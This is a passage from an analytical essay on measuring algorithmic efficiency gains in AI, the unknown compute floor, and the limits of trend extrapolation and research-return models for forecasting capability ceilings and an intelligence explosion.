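The new algorithm and the new data together give a 20-fold improvement. The algorithm gives a 4-fold improvement on the old data and 8-fold on the new, while the data gives a 2.5-fold improvement with the old algorithm and 5-fold with the new. Even a perfect experiment can't produce a single correct split of the total gain, because each change increases the gain from the other. Researchers can still report all four separate factors, which is better than attributing the whole gain to algorithms.

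The experiment is affordable at small sizes, but outsiders can't run it with a leading company's data, which is usually secret. The distinction between better algorithms and better data affects forecasts because the two could stop producing gains at different times. A developer can use a better algorithm in any future run, but once it has removed all the bad text from a dataset, it can't gain by removing it again.

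### An argument for a floor

With all of this in place, researchers would have C_t for the past and present, but still not C*. Finding C* would take an argument that covers algorithms nobody has invented. The matrix multiplication proof covers them, which was possible because the task has an exact definition: an algorithm must give the correct product for every pair of matrices, using operations from a short list. No comparable definition exists for "do the work of a good scientist". Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is precise enough to prove theorems about, but it is uncomputable and depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

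Researchers could get a valid floor from one precisely defined task within the larger one. If a system at level k must be able to multiply any two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices exactly by ordinary arithmetic, it needs at least 3 million multiplications to use that ability once. But this floor doesn't help estimate what is possible with 10^25 FLOP, which is more than 10^18 times larger. A useful floor would have to cover the hard parts of the work, such as choosing a promising hypothesis, and nobody has stated these as mathematical problems.

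AI systems are now proving lower bounds that people had failed to prove for decades, so lower bounds for more of these exactly specified tasks may follow quickly. Better theorem-proving won't produce a lower bound for general intelligence until someone can state the theorem to be proved. For now, forecasters can look for weaker limits in physics or in comparisons with the human brain, or they can assume a lower bound without proof, as computer scientists did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

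## How much algorithmic efficiency has been measured to improve

Researchers can't yet derive the efficiency floor for general intelligence, but they can estimate how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys these estimates, which, including their error bars, range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the survey and has worked on several of the estimates, guesses that the factor is about 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Over five years, a yearly factor of 2 would cut the compute 32-fold, and a factor of 50 would cut it more than 300 million-fold.

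### Image recognition and language-model loss

One of the earliest measurements used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much training compute newer methods needed to recognise the objects in these photographs as well as AlexNet, a neural network that had set a new standard in 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that they found a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019. A single fixed target makes the comparison clean, but AlexNet's level was undemanding by 2019, and the compute needed to reach harder levels may have fallen at a different rate.

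Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed ImageNet score halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months (reported in Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Genewein and colleagues summarise the two studies as a threefold efficiency gain each year, which is higher than either central estimate but well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

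Ho and his colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date. Better methods appear in the formula as extra "effective" parameters and data, so a newer model performs like a larger, older one trained on more text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A decade at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 20,000, and *On the Origin* uses a total of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

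The formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to separate the two effects on the loss statistically. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or much too low. Ho accepts that efficiency may have grown up to nine times more slowly than the paper estimated.

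### Compute for a fixed capability, capability for fixed compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with the capability scale behind the ECI. It assumes that capability C rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year.

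The compute required to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. With compute held constant, capability rises by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved. At that pace, a company that never increased its training compute would take about three and a half years to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's.

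The plausible range is very wide, from 1 to 50 for the yearly factor and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the capability gain. Much of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a yearly factor of 20. A lower k raises the yearly factor for two reasons. Extra compute explains less of the improvement in AI, so better algorithms must explain more, and each unit of improvement is equivalent to more compute. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

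Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raised the estimate to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This version comes closer to the efficiency curve because it follows the best algorithms.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first year of the sample and the last nine months. That is enough to raise a model's score from 30% to about 46% with no extra compute. On difficult competition mathematics, the compute needed fell by a factor of 11.

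Differences between developers were even larger. By the study's estimates, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently as they did. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

The efficiency curve tracks the model that used the least compute to reach each level of performance, and by that standard progress was much faster than the average. The least compute a major developer used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years, from roughly 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold. But this minimum is easy to distort, because the model that sets it may owe its score to tuning for the test or to distillation from a larger model, whose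 compute the study leaves out.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. That figure depends partly on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. The sample also ends before the period when, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, better algorithms produced much of the gain.

The next table converts the estimates to yearly factors.

| Task | Yearly factor | 95% interval or range |
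|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's level on ImageNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| Any fixed ImageNet score | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Fixed language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Fixed capability on many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Fixed MMLU-Pro score, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5 | not given |

Epoch AI gets a similar estimate, a gain of two to five times a year, by comparing two OpenAI models. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. The estimates roughly agree, which makes a gain of several times a year plausible. But they are weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be, because the language-model studies share many of their models and all attribute to software the improvements that compute doesn't explain.

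### The falling cost of answers

The compute needed for each answer has also fallen. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated the rate from the prices of open-weight models, which should stay fairly close to costs because any firm can host the models and compete. After removing a hardware improvement of about 1.3 times a year, they attributed a threefold yearly fall to algorithms. Tadepalli gives their estimate as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The estimate is based on a small set of models from between April 2024 and November 2025.

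Prices have fallen considerably faster than that. Genewein and colleagues cite Gundlach's study, which found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman, which found an average factor of 13. An earlier Epoch AI study found factors from 9 to 900, depending on the benchmark and score. Prices have fallen faster than efficiency has improved partly because developers compete on price, and partly because they have moved some of the cost into training, by giving small models far more text than would minimise training compute.

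The uncertainty greatly affects projected costs. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if better hardware and algorithms together cut costs by a cautious fourfold a year, a computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. At 13-fold a year, it would cost about $200.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training models with old methods. Its transformers had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the largest was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3.

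The researchers undid several improvements one at a time. These included changes to the function each artificial neuron applies to its input, how the network keeps its internal numbers in a manageable range, how it represents word order, the schedule for the size of training steps, and the optimiser, which is the rule that adjusts the parameters. Most of these changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would suggest. Adding published estimates for changes the researchers didn't test, such as better tokenizers and data, still left the total below 100-fold, while Ho's estimate for the period was 22,000-fold.

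Algorithmic improvements whose benefit depends on scale could explain most of the gap. In these experiments, each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of a transformer's reducible loss but only about 14% of an LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the same trends hold at larger scales, the factor was about 77 for the training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

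The gain also depended on scale when developers changed how they divided compute between a bigger model and more text. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan implied that a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later found that both should grow roughly tenfold. The earlier advice was nearly as good at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but it wastes more compute as training runs grow.

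For a typical large training run in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, all the changes together give an extrapolated efficiency gain of 3,360 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 in the overall gain unexplained. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation is long because the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP. If the true difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Ho also notes that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale, which small experiments can't show. The researchers acknowledge that better tuning might have improved the LSTMs, and they found little earlier work on how LSTMs scale.

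Some algorithmic gains grow with model size for ordinary engineering reasons. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. It makes little difference to small models but helps large ones much more, because memory is scarce at that size. Layer normalisation, by contrast, has helped at every size.

If gains depend on scale, there may be no single yearly rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin* illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token. If developers train larger and larger models of this kind and invent nothing else, the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as runs get larger. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.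 A statement such as "efficiency triples every year" therefore needs a reference method and an amount of compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the algorithmic gain over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from a decade of better hardware.

But scale can't be the whole explanation. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 survey even though training compute grew little.

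### Progress with compute held fixed

Scale dependence matters most for predicting how far better algorithms could take AI if training runs stopped growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better model using new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the scaling law for the old algorithms, matching the new model would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports an efficiency gain of 10/3, or about 3.3.

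Some of that gain exists only because the new run was larger. To remove this part, the company could train a model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. This model would be weaker than the one from the larger run, and the old algorithms could match it with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5. The original figure overstated the exponential growth rate by nearly a third.

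Davidson thinks the bias in practice is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, which gives their compute less time to grow between measurements and keeps the reference method recent. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency at 10^24 FLOP and quadruples it at 10^26. A company that adopts it at 10^24 will record a twofold gain. By the time its runs reach 10^26 FLOP, both recipes being compared include the method, so its growing advantage doesn't affect the comparison. Comparing the latest recipe with one that predates the method would show the full fourfold gain.

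In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman argues for a larger correction. He uses figures from an earlier version of *On the Origin* to compare a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, when compute was growing, with a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so the rate would be much lower still without it.

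Even this may understate the effect. *On the Origin* counts mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Tillman cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain was still growing with compute.

Davidson and Tillman are largely correcting different numbers. Frequent measurement could keep the bias small in a company's private figures, but most published estimates cover several years, and some go back to 2012. Tillman's larger correction is more appropriate for these published estimates.

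Tillman argues that scale-dependent improvements are easier to notice in large experiments, where their benefits are bigger, and that some may look harmful in small ones. Even if a company measures its gains every quarter, those gains could therefore include methods that it found only because its runs kept growing. Tillman adds that past rates are thus a poor guide to future ones, which could be higher or lower, since very large runs might make many more improvements available than past runs did.

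### Whether better data count

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training text. Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared results on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

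Used together, they improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains (12 × 3.7) gives 44-fold, which exaggerates the total, as it did in Gundlach's experiments. Patel and Han suggest several reasons why their yearly figure is below the usual estimate of about 3, including the small scale of their experiments and the choice of benchmarks. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which their experiments could not measure.

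*On the Origin* attributes at most a threefold gain to better data, based on published estimates. Its own experiments could not detect such a gain, because every model trained on the same collection of web pages.

Better text may also help less at larger scale. Patel and Han suggest that a large model has room for low-quality text that would crowd out something useful in a small one. Tillman cites a paper that claims it is best not to filter the data at all, given enough compute.

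Which data counts as better also depends on the test. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include them. Patel and Han found something similar with the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers. Models trained on it did worse on OLMES than models trained on an older collection of web pages. Some of the measured gain from data therefore comes from a closer match between the training data and the test.

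Whether better data should count as better algorithms depends on how developers obtained the data. A program that filters web pages is an algorithm, and any compute it uses belongs in the total. If a larger model (the "teacher") generated the text, the answer depends on whether the teacher's compute counts. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Text commissioned from experts takes human labour, which FLOP don't measure.

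Ho counts all of this as "software progress". This broad category works well for predicting how cheaply developers will reach a known capability next year. It is less suited to forecasting a ceiling, because gains from selecting text can run out, and most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl.

### What companies could publish

Davidson and Tillman discuss the missing evidence in a Forethought podcast episode, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), which argues for publishing data that AI companies now keep private. Tadepalli also calls for better data on efficiency in leading models, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

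In Davidson's example, a company already has its new model and probably a scaling law for the old recipe. It would need to add only the new recipe's result at the old scale, which it may be able to estimate from smaller runs it has already done. Results at three or four sizes would also show whether the gain grows with compute.

A company could publish its algorithmic efficiency ratios without revealing its training recipe. For outsiders to use them, it would have to name the reference method and the test, say whether the training data had changed, and count the compute used by any teacher model. It should also report results both before and after reinforcement learning, since most public estimates leave out the latter.

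### The measured part of the curve

The experiments that train models with old and new methods side by side stop at about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the compute in Davidson's example. For larger runs, researchers have to rely on the models that companies happened to release. Those models provide useful evidence about performance levels that several generations have reached, such as 15% on MMLU-Pro, but much less about levels first reached recently. When only one model has reached a level, nobody can calculate how fast the compute needed to reach it is falling until another model does so with less compute.

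The contribution of reinforcement learning is mostly unknown. Ho and a colleague estimated that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made answers more expensive. Tillman knows of no study that shows how such gains change with scale. He suspects they grow, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward its successes, and small models may never do so.

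No one has measured efficiency gains above the level of the best existing system, because the compute needed to reach those levels is unknown and researchers cannot track its decline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a formula that can be extended to those levels, but only by assuming that capability at fixed compute will keep rising by 0.3 units a year. Nothing in the formula could make that gain stop, so it can give a date for every level of capability, including levels that may be impossible to reach with that much compute.

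## Why the missing curve limits forecasts of ceilings

To forecast a capability ceiling from measurements of AI progress, a forecaster must extrapolate from the part of the efficiency curve that researchers have measured to the part that no system has reached. The argument that nobody can currently do this has four premises.

1. A forecast of the ceiling needs capability as a function of compute and algorithms, because the ceiling is the highest value of that function for a given amount of compute.
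2. That function needs a scale of capability that keeps its meaning above the level of present systems.
3. No such scale exists.
4. Past gains in algorithmic efficiency don't reveal the efficiency floor, the least compute that any possible algorithm would need.
5. Therefore nobody can forecast the height of the ceiling by this route.

The lack of a scale and the unknown floor are separate obstacles, because even with a perfect scale, researchers would not know what undiscovered algorithms could do.

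### Extrapolating trends

Premise 1 may ask for too much. A forecaster could ignore compute and algorithms, plot capability against time and extend the line.

But it isn't obvious which curve to extend. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated this.

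On three of the measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for models without reasoning training and another for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, but the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a bend. On the other three measures, several accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

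None of the eight curves has a built-in ceiling. That was reasonable in a study of acceleration, but it means the results are not evidence against a ceiling.

Over a year or two, extrapolation has a fairly good record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended its capability trend of 0.55 units a year from October 2025 to October 2028, and forecast a capability of 4.4 units and a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The paper doesn't define a week, but its formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units, which is closer to 17 calendar weeks of 168 hours than to 17 working weeks of 40 hours.

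That trend line reached about 161 on the ECI's scale in June 2026. The best model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, so progress was a little over a month ahead of the forecast. For November 2026, the line implies a time horizon of about 39 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours that month, on harder tasks than METR had used before. Since the formula had also overestimated GPT-5's horizon by about 30%, the forecast has been roughly accurate so far.

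Forecasters who departed from the trend have sometimes done worse than the trend itself. In January 2026 Cotra estimated that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she decided she had been much too conservative and raised her estimate to over 100 hours. METR's November figure is far closer to her original forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

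ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a similar experience. Some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 had seemed fairly compelling, and might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had sped up, but only moderately: the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically.

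Extrapolation does worse when a new method changes the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a line drawn in September 2024 would have been too low over the following year, probably because developers adopted reasoning models quickly. Forecasters also can't count on spotting such changes early. The paper tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated data, and when the data contained none, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

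Forecasts that assume different rates also diverge quickly as they extend further into the future. Kinniment and colleagues put the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and applies that rate and the three older ones.

| Doubling time | Time horizon in October 2028 |
|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | about 270 hours |
| 185 days (2024) | about 370 hours |
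| 135 days (2025) | about 980 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | about 2,300 hours |

After less than two years, the highest forecast is more than eight times the lowest, even though every rate comes from the same series of measurements.

### Why early data don't show a ceiling

A forecast of a ceiling is harder still, because a curve that will eventually level off can look straight for years. Take a score that starts at 0 and rises by about 10 points a year. One formula that levels off at a ceiling L is

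score = L × tanh(10t/L),

where t is the time in years and tanh is a function that is almost straight near zero and then flattens towards 1. The next table compares this formula with a straight line and with the hyperbola 10t/(1 − t/100), which reaches infinity in year 100.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | Straight line | Infinite in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
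| 2 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 100.0 | 111.1 |
| 20 | 96.4 | 152.3 | 200.0 | 250.0 |

After three years, less than 2 points separate the four curves. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about 7 ECI points wide, so three years of data this uncertain would not show which curve was correct. By year 20, one curve has almost leveled off and another has begun to rise very steeply.

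Better measurements would help in this example, but not in every case. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies S-shaped growth, where one process drives growth and another slows it. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth but very little about the slowing. In one of the paper's examples, a quantity grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 therefore coincide until the lowest begins to bend, and even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish them.

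Forecasters who know that a ceiling exists can still place it too early or too low. The world's oil is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that global production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters went on predicting an imminent peak for decades while production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply from the start.

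An S-curve fitted to METR's data had the same weakness. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted the curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it directly to the horizons, while METR fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons.

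An S-curve of this type reaches its turning point at half its final height. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5's result must level off at no more than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours when Cotra made her forecast in January, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

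Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible. They also propose a model that multiplies an S-curve for the base model's abilities by another for reasoning. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one begins to level off. In this model, a steady exponential trend lasts as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

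Their estimate put the turning point for reasoning at June 2026, but the doubling time METR reported in November was shorter than the one for 2025. The general idea may still be right, in which case extrapolation is even less useful for finding a ceiling, because past data contain no information about S-curves that have not yet begun.

### Levels above present systems

Premise 2 is not too demanding either, even though an ordinal scale is enough to define a ceiling. A forecaster still has to say which level is the highest, and that level has to mean something.

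If one forecaster put the ceiling at 300 on the ECI and another put it at 400, no existing test could show which was correct. Under Epoch AI's formula, a model at 300 would score 99.99% on WinoGrande, and one at 400 would score 99.9998%. Both would also get nearly everything right on a harder benchmark designed for today's models. Yet the 100-point difference is five times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Someone would have to write harder tests, and the choice of those tests would determine what the extra 100 points meant.

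METR's time horizon is a possible counterexample to premise 3, because it seems to avoid this problem by using units everyone understands, such as months and years. However, Cotra doubts that the concept will still work for tasks longer than a few weeks. A one-hour job, such as fixing one bug, is almost impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and most projects that take several years of work consist of many shorter tasks.

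In the extreme case, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Its measured horizon might then jump from weeks to decades with little change in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Either way, a longer time no longer reliably means a harder task. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring how long a large team would take. That would remove some of the exaggeration, but the scale would still end at tasks that people can do.

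If the 17-week forecast comes true, for example, METR will be able to report the number, but people may reasonably disagree about how much more capable a 17-week model is than a two-week one.

### Modelling the returns to research

Forecasters might be able to detect the efficiency floor before anyone reaches it. If algorithms were getting close to it, each improvement should take more research than the last. Forecasters could measure these diminishing returns and calculate where progress will stop, which would undermine premise 4.

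This approach goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made this a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement a system gets when it reinvests its cognitive work in improving itself. Progress accelerates if each round of improvement makes a larger one possible, and fades if each makes only a smaller one possible.

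Economists already had a suitable model. In a 1995 model by Charles Jones, new ideas come from research effort and from the existing stock of ideas, which can make further ones easier or harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to AI in September 2026. In their version, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. With training compute and the number of human researchers fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if

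(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity or a ratio of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The return to research is roughly the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1.

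They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. This number depends on defining capability as e^ECI. In Epoch AI's data, 1% more training compute is associated with about 0.065 more ECI points, which raises e^ECI by about 6.5%. They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

For the loop to sustain itself, each additional ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5). The evidence is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% a point. They conclude that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

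### What happens when the scale changes

GPT-5 scores 20 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Defining capability as e^ECI has the odd consequence of making GPT-5 e^20, or about 485 million, times as capable. If capability were e^(ECI/10) instead, GPT-5 would be only 7.4 times as capable. The benchmark results give no reason to prefer either definition.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't affect the test for self-sustaining acceleration. The table applies three definitions to the same evidence. The last uses METR's time horizon and assumes that it doubles with every five ECI points. The elasticities are slightly more exact than the percentages above, since a fourfold gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or 0.087.

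| Definition of capability | Effect of efficiency on capability | Effect of capability on research | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^ECI | 6.5 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| e^(ECI/10) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Time horizon | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

With a return to research of 1, the product has to exceed 1, but it is 0.56 under every definition. If a new scale makes capability respond ten times less to algorithms, it also makes research respond ten times more to each percentage change in capability, and the two changes cancel. This holds for any scale that rises smoothly with the ECI, so answering this question doesn't require a natural unit of intelligence.

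The cancellation fails if the two elasticities come from different scales. Suppose one research group publishes the 6.5, using e^ECI, and another publishes the 0.62, using time horizons. Multiplying them gives about 4, well above the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Multiplying the other two figures, 0.90 and 0.087, gives about 0.08, which suggests there is almost no feedback loop. Both results come from the same evidence as the 0.56.

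This mistake is easy to make because few studies measure the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues discuss another way to estimate the effect of capability on research, which requires knowing the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of a weaker one. Their estimate of this, an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3, assumes that capability is e^ECI. To calculate it, they had to divide estimates from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, which they list as a weakness. The two studies may not have measured the same thing, even if their scales share a name.

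Even two estimates on the same scale can disagree. The estimate of 6.5 ECI points comes from comparing many models. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the apparent benefit of compute may come from algorithms. The Llama estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 0.168 units, is less prone to this problem and converts to about 4 ECI points. With that figure, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 25% to sustain acceleration, and the product in the table would fall to 0.35.

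The cancellation also applies only to acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. Whether capability itself accelerates depends on the scale, so the same series of models can show steady progress on one scale and accelerating progress on another. Cunningham and colleagues therefore include a term for how capability's response to better algorithms changes as the algorithms improve. They estimate that this term is close to zero when capability is measured as e^ECI, but it would be negative on a scale with an upper limit.

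In Tadepalli's model, the level of AI technology has no natural units, so the data determine the separate elasticities only up to a common factor. He therefore estimates ratios in which that factor cancels. One ratio compares gains in efficiency with the research needed to produce them, and the other does the same for the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Both have to exceed 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

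### Why returns don't locate the floor

These models address the speed of progress without needing an absolute scale, but they don't give the height of the ceiling. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency is a constant multiplied by a power of the technology level, so it can rise forever. In an explosion, the technology level becomes infinite in finite time, and so does efficiency. Real algorithms could not become infinitely efficient if each task requires a minimum amount of compute. The equation omits this minimum because nobody knows what it is.

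If such a model includes a floor, efficiency gains stop once algorithms reach the minimum compute. If present algorithms use 1,000 times that minimum and efficiency triples each year, they will reach the floor in a little over six years. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, they will reach it in less than eight months. The ceiling is the same in both cases because it depends on the factor of 1,000, which the forecaster had to assume.

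Cunningham and colleagues describe some limits that researchers can calculate. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its possible speed, for example, better code can at most double the program's speed. A part that doesn't improve can also limit the whole system. Say a model's training consists of two processes that each take half the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. These limits apply to known programs with a known structure, and someone might still find a design that didn't need the unimproved process at all.

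Falling returns are also ambiguous evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment in which METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could still make progress, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so the agents had reached their own limit while further improvements still existed.

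Progress on matrix multiplication had almost stopped well above the floor before a different approach reached the floor within months. So a slowdown can mean that algorithms are near the floor, or that the current researchers have run out of ideas. If returns stay high, the floor could be anywhere below the best algorithm found so far.

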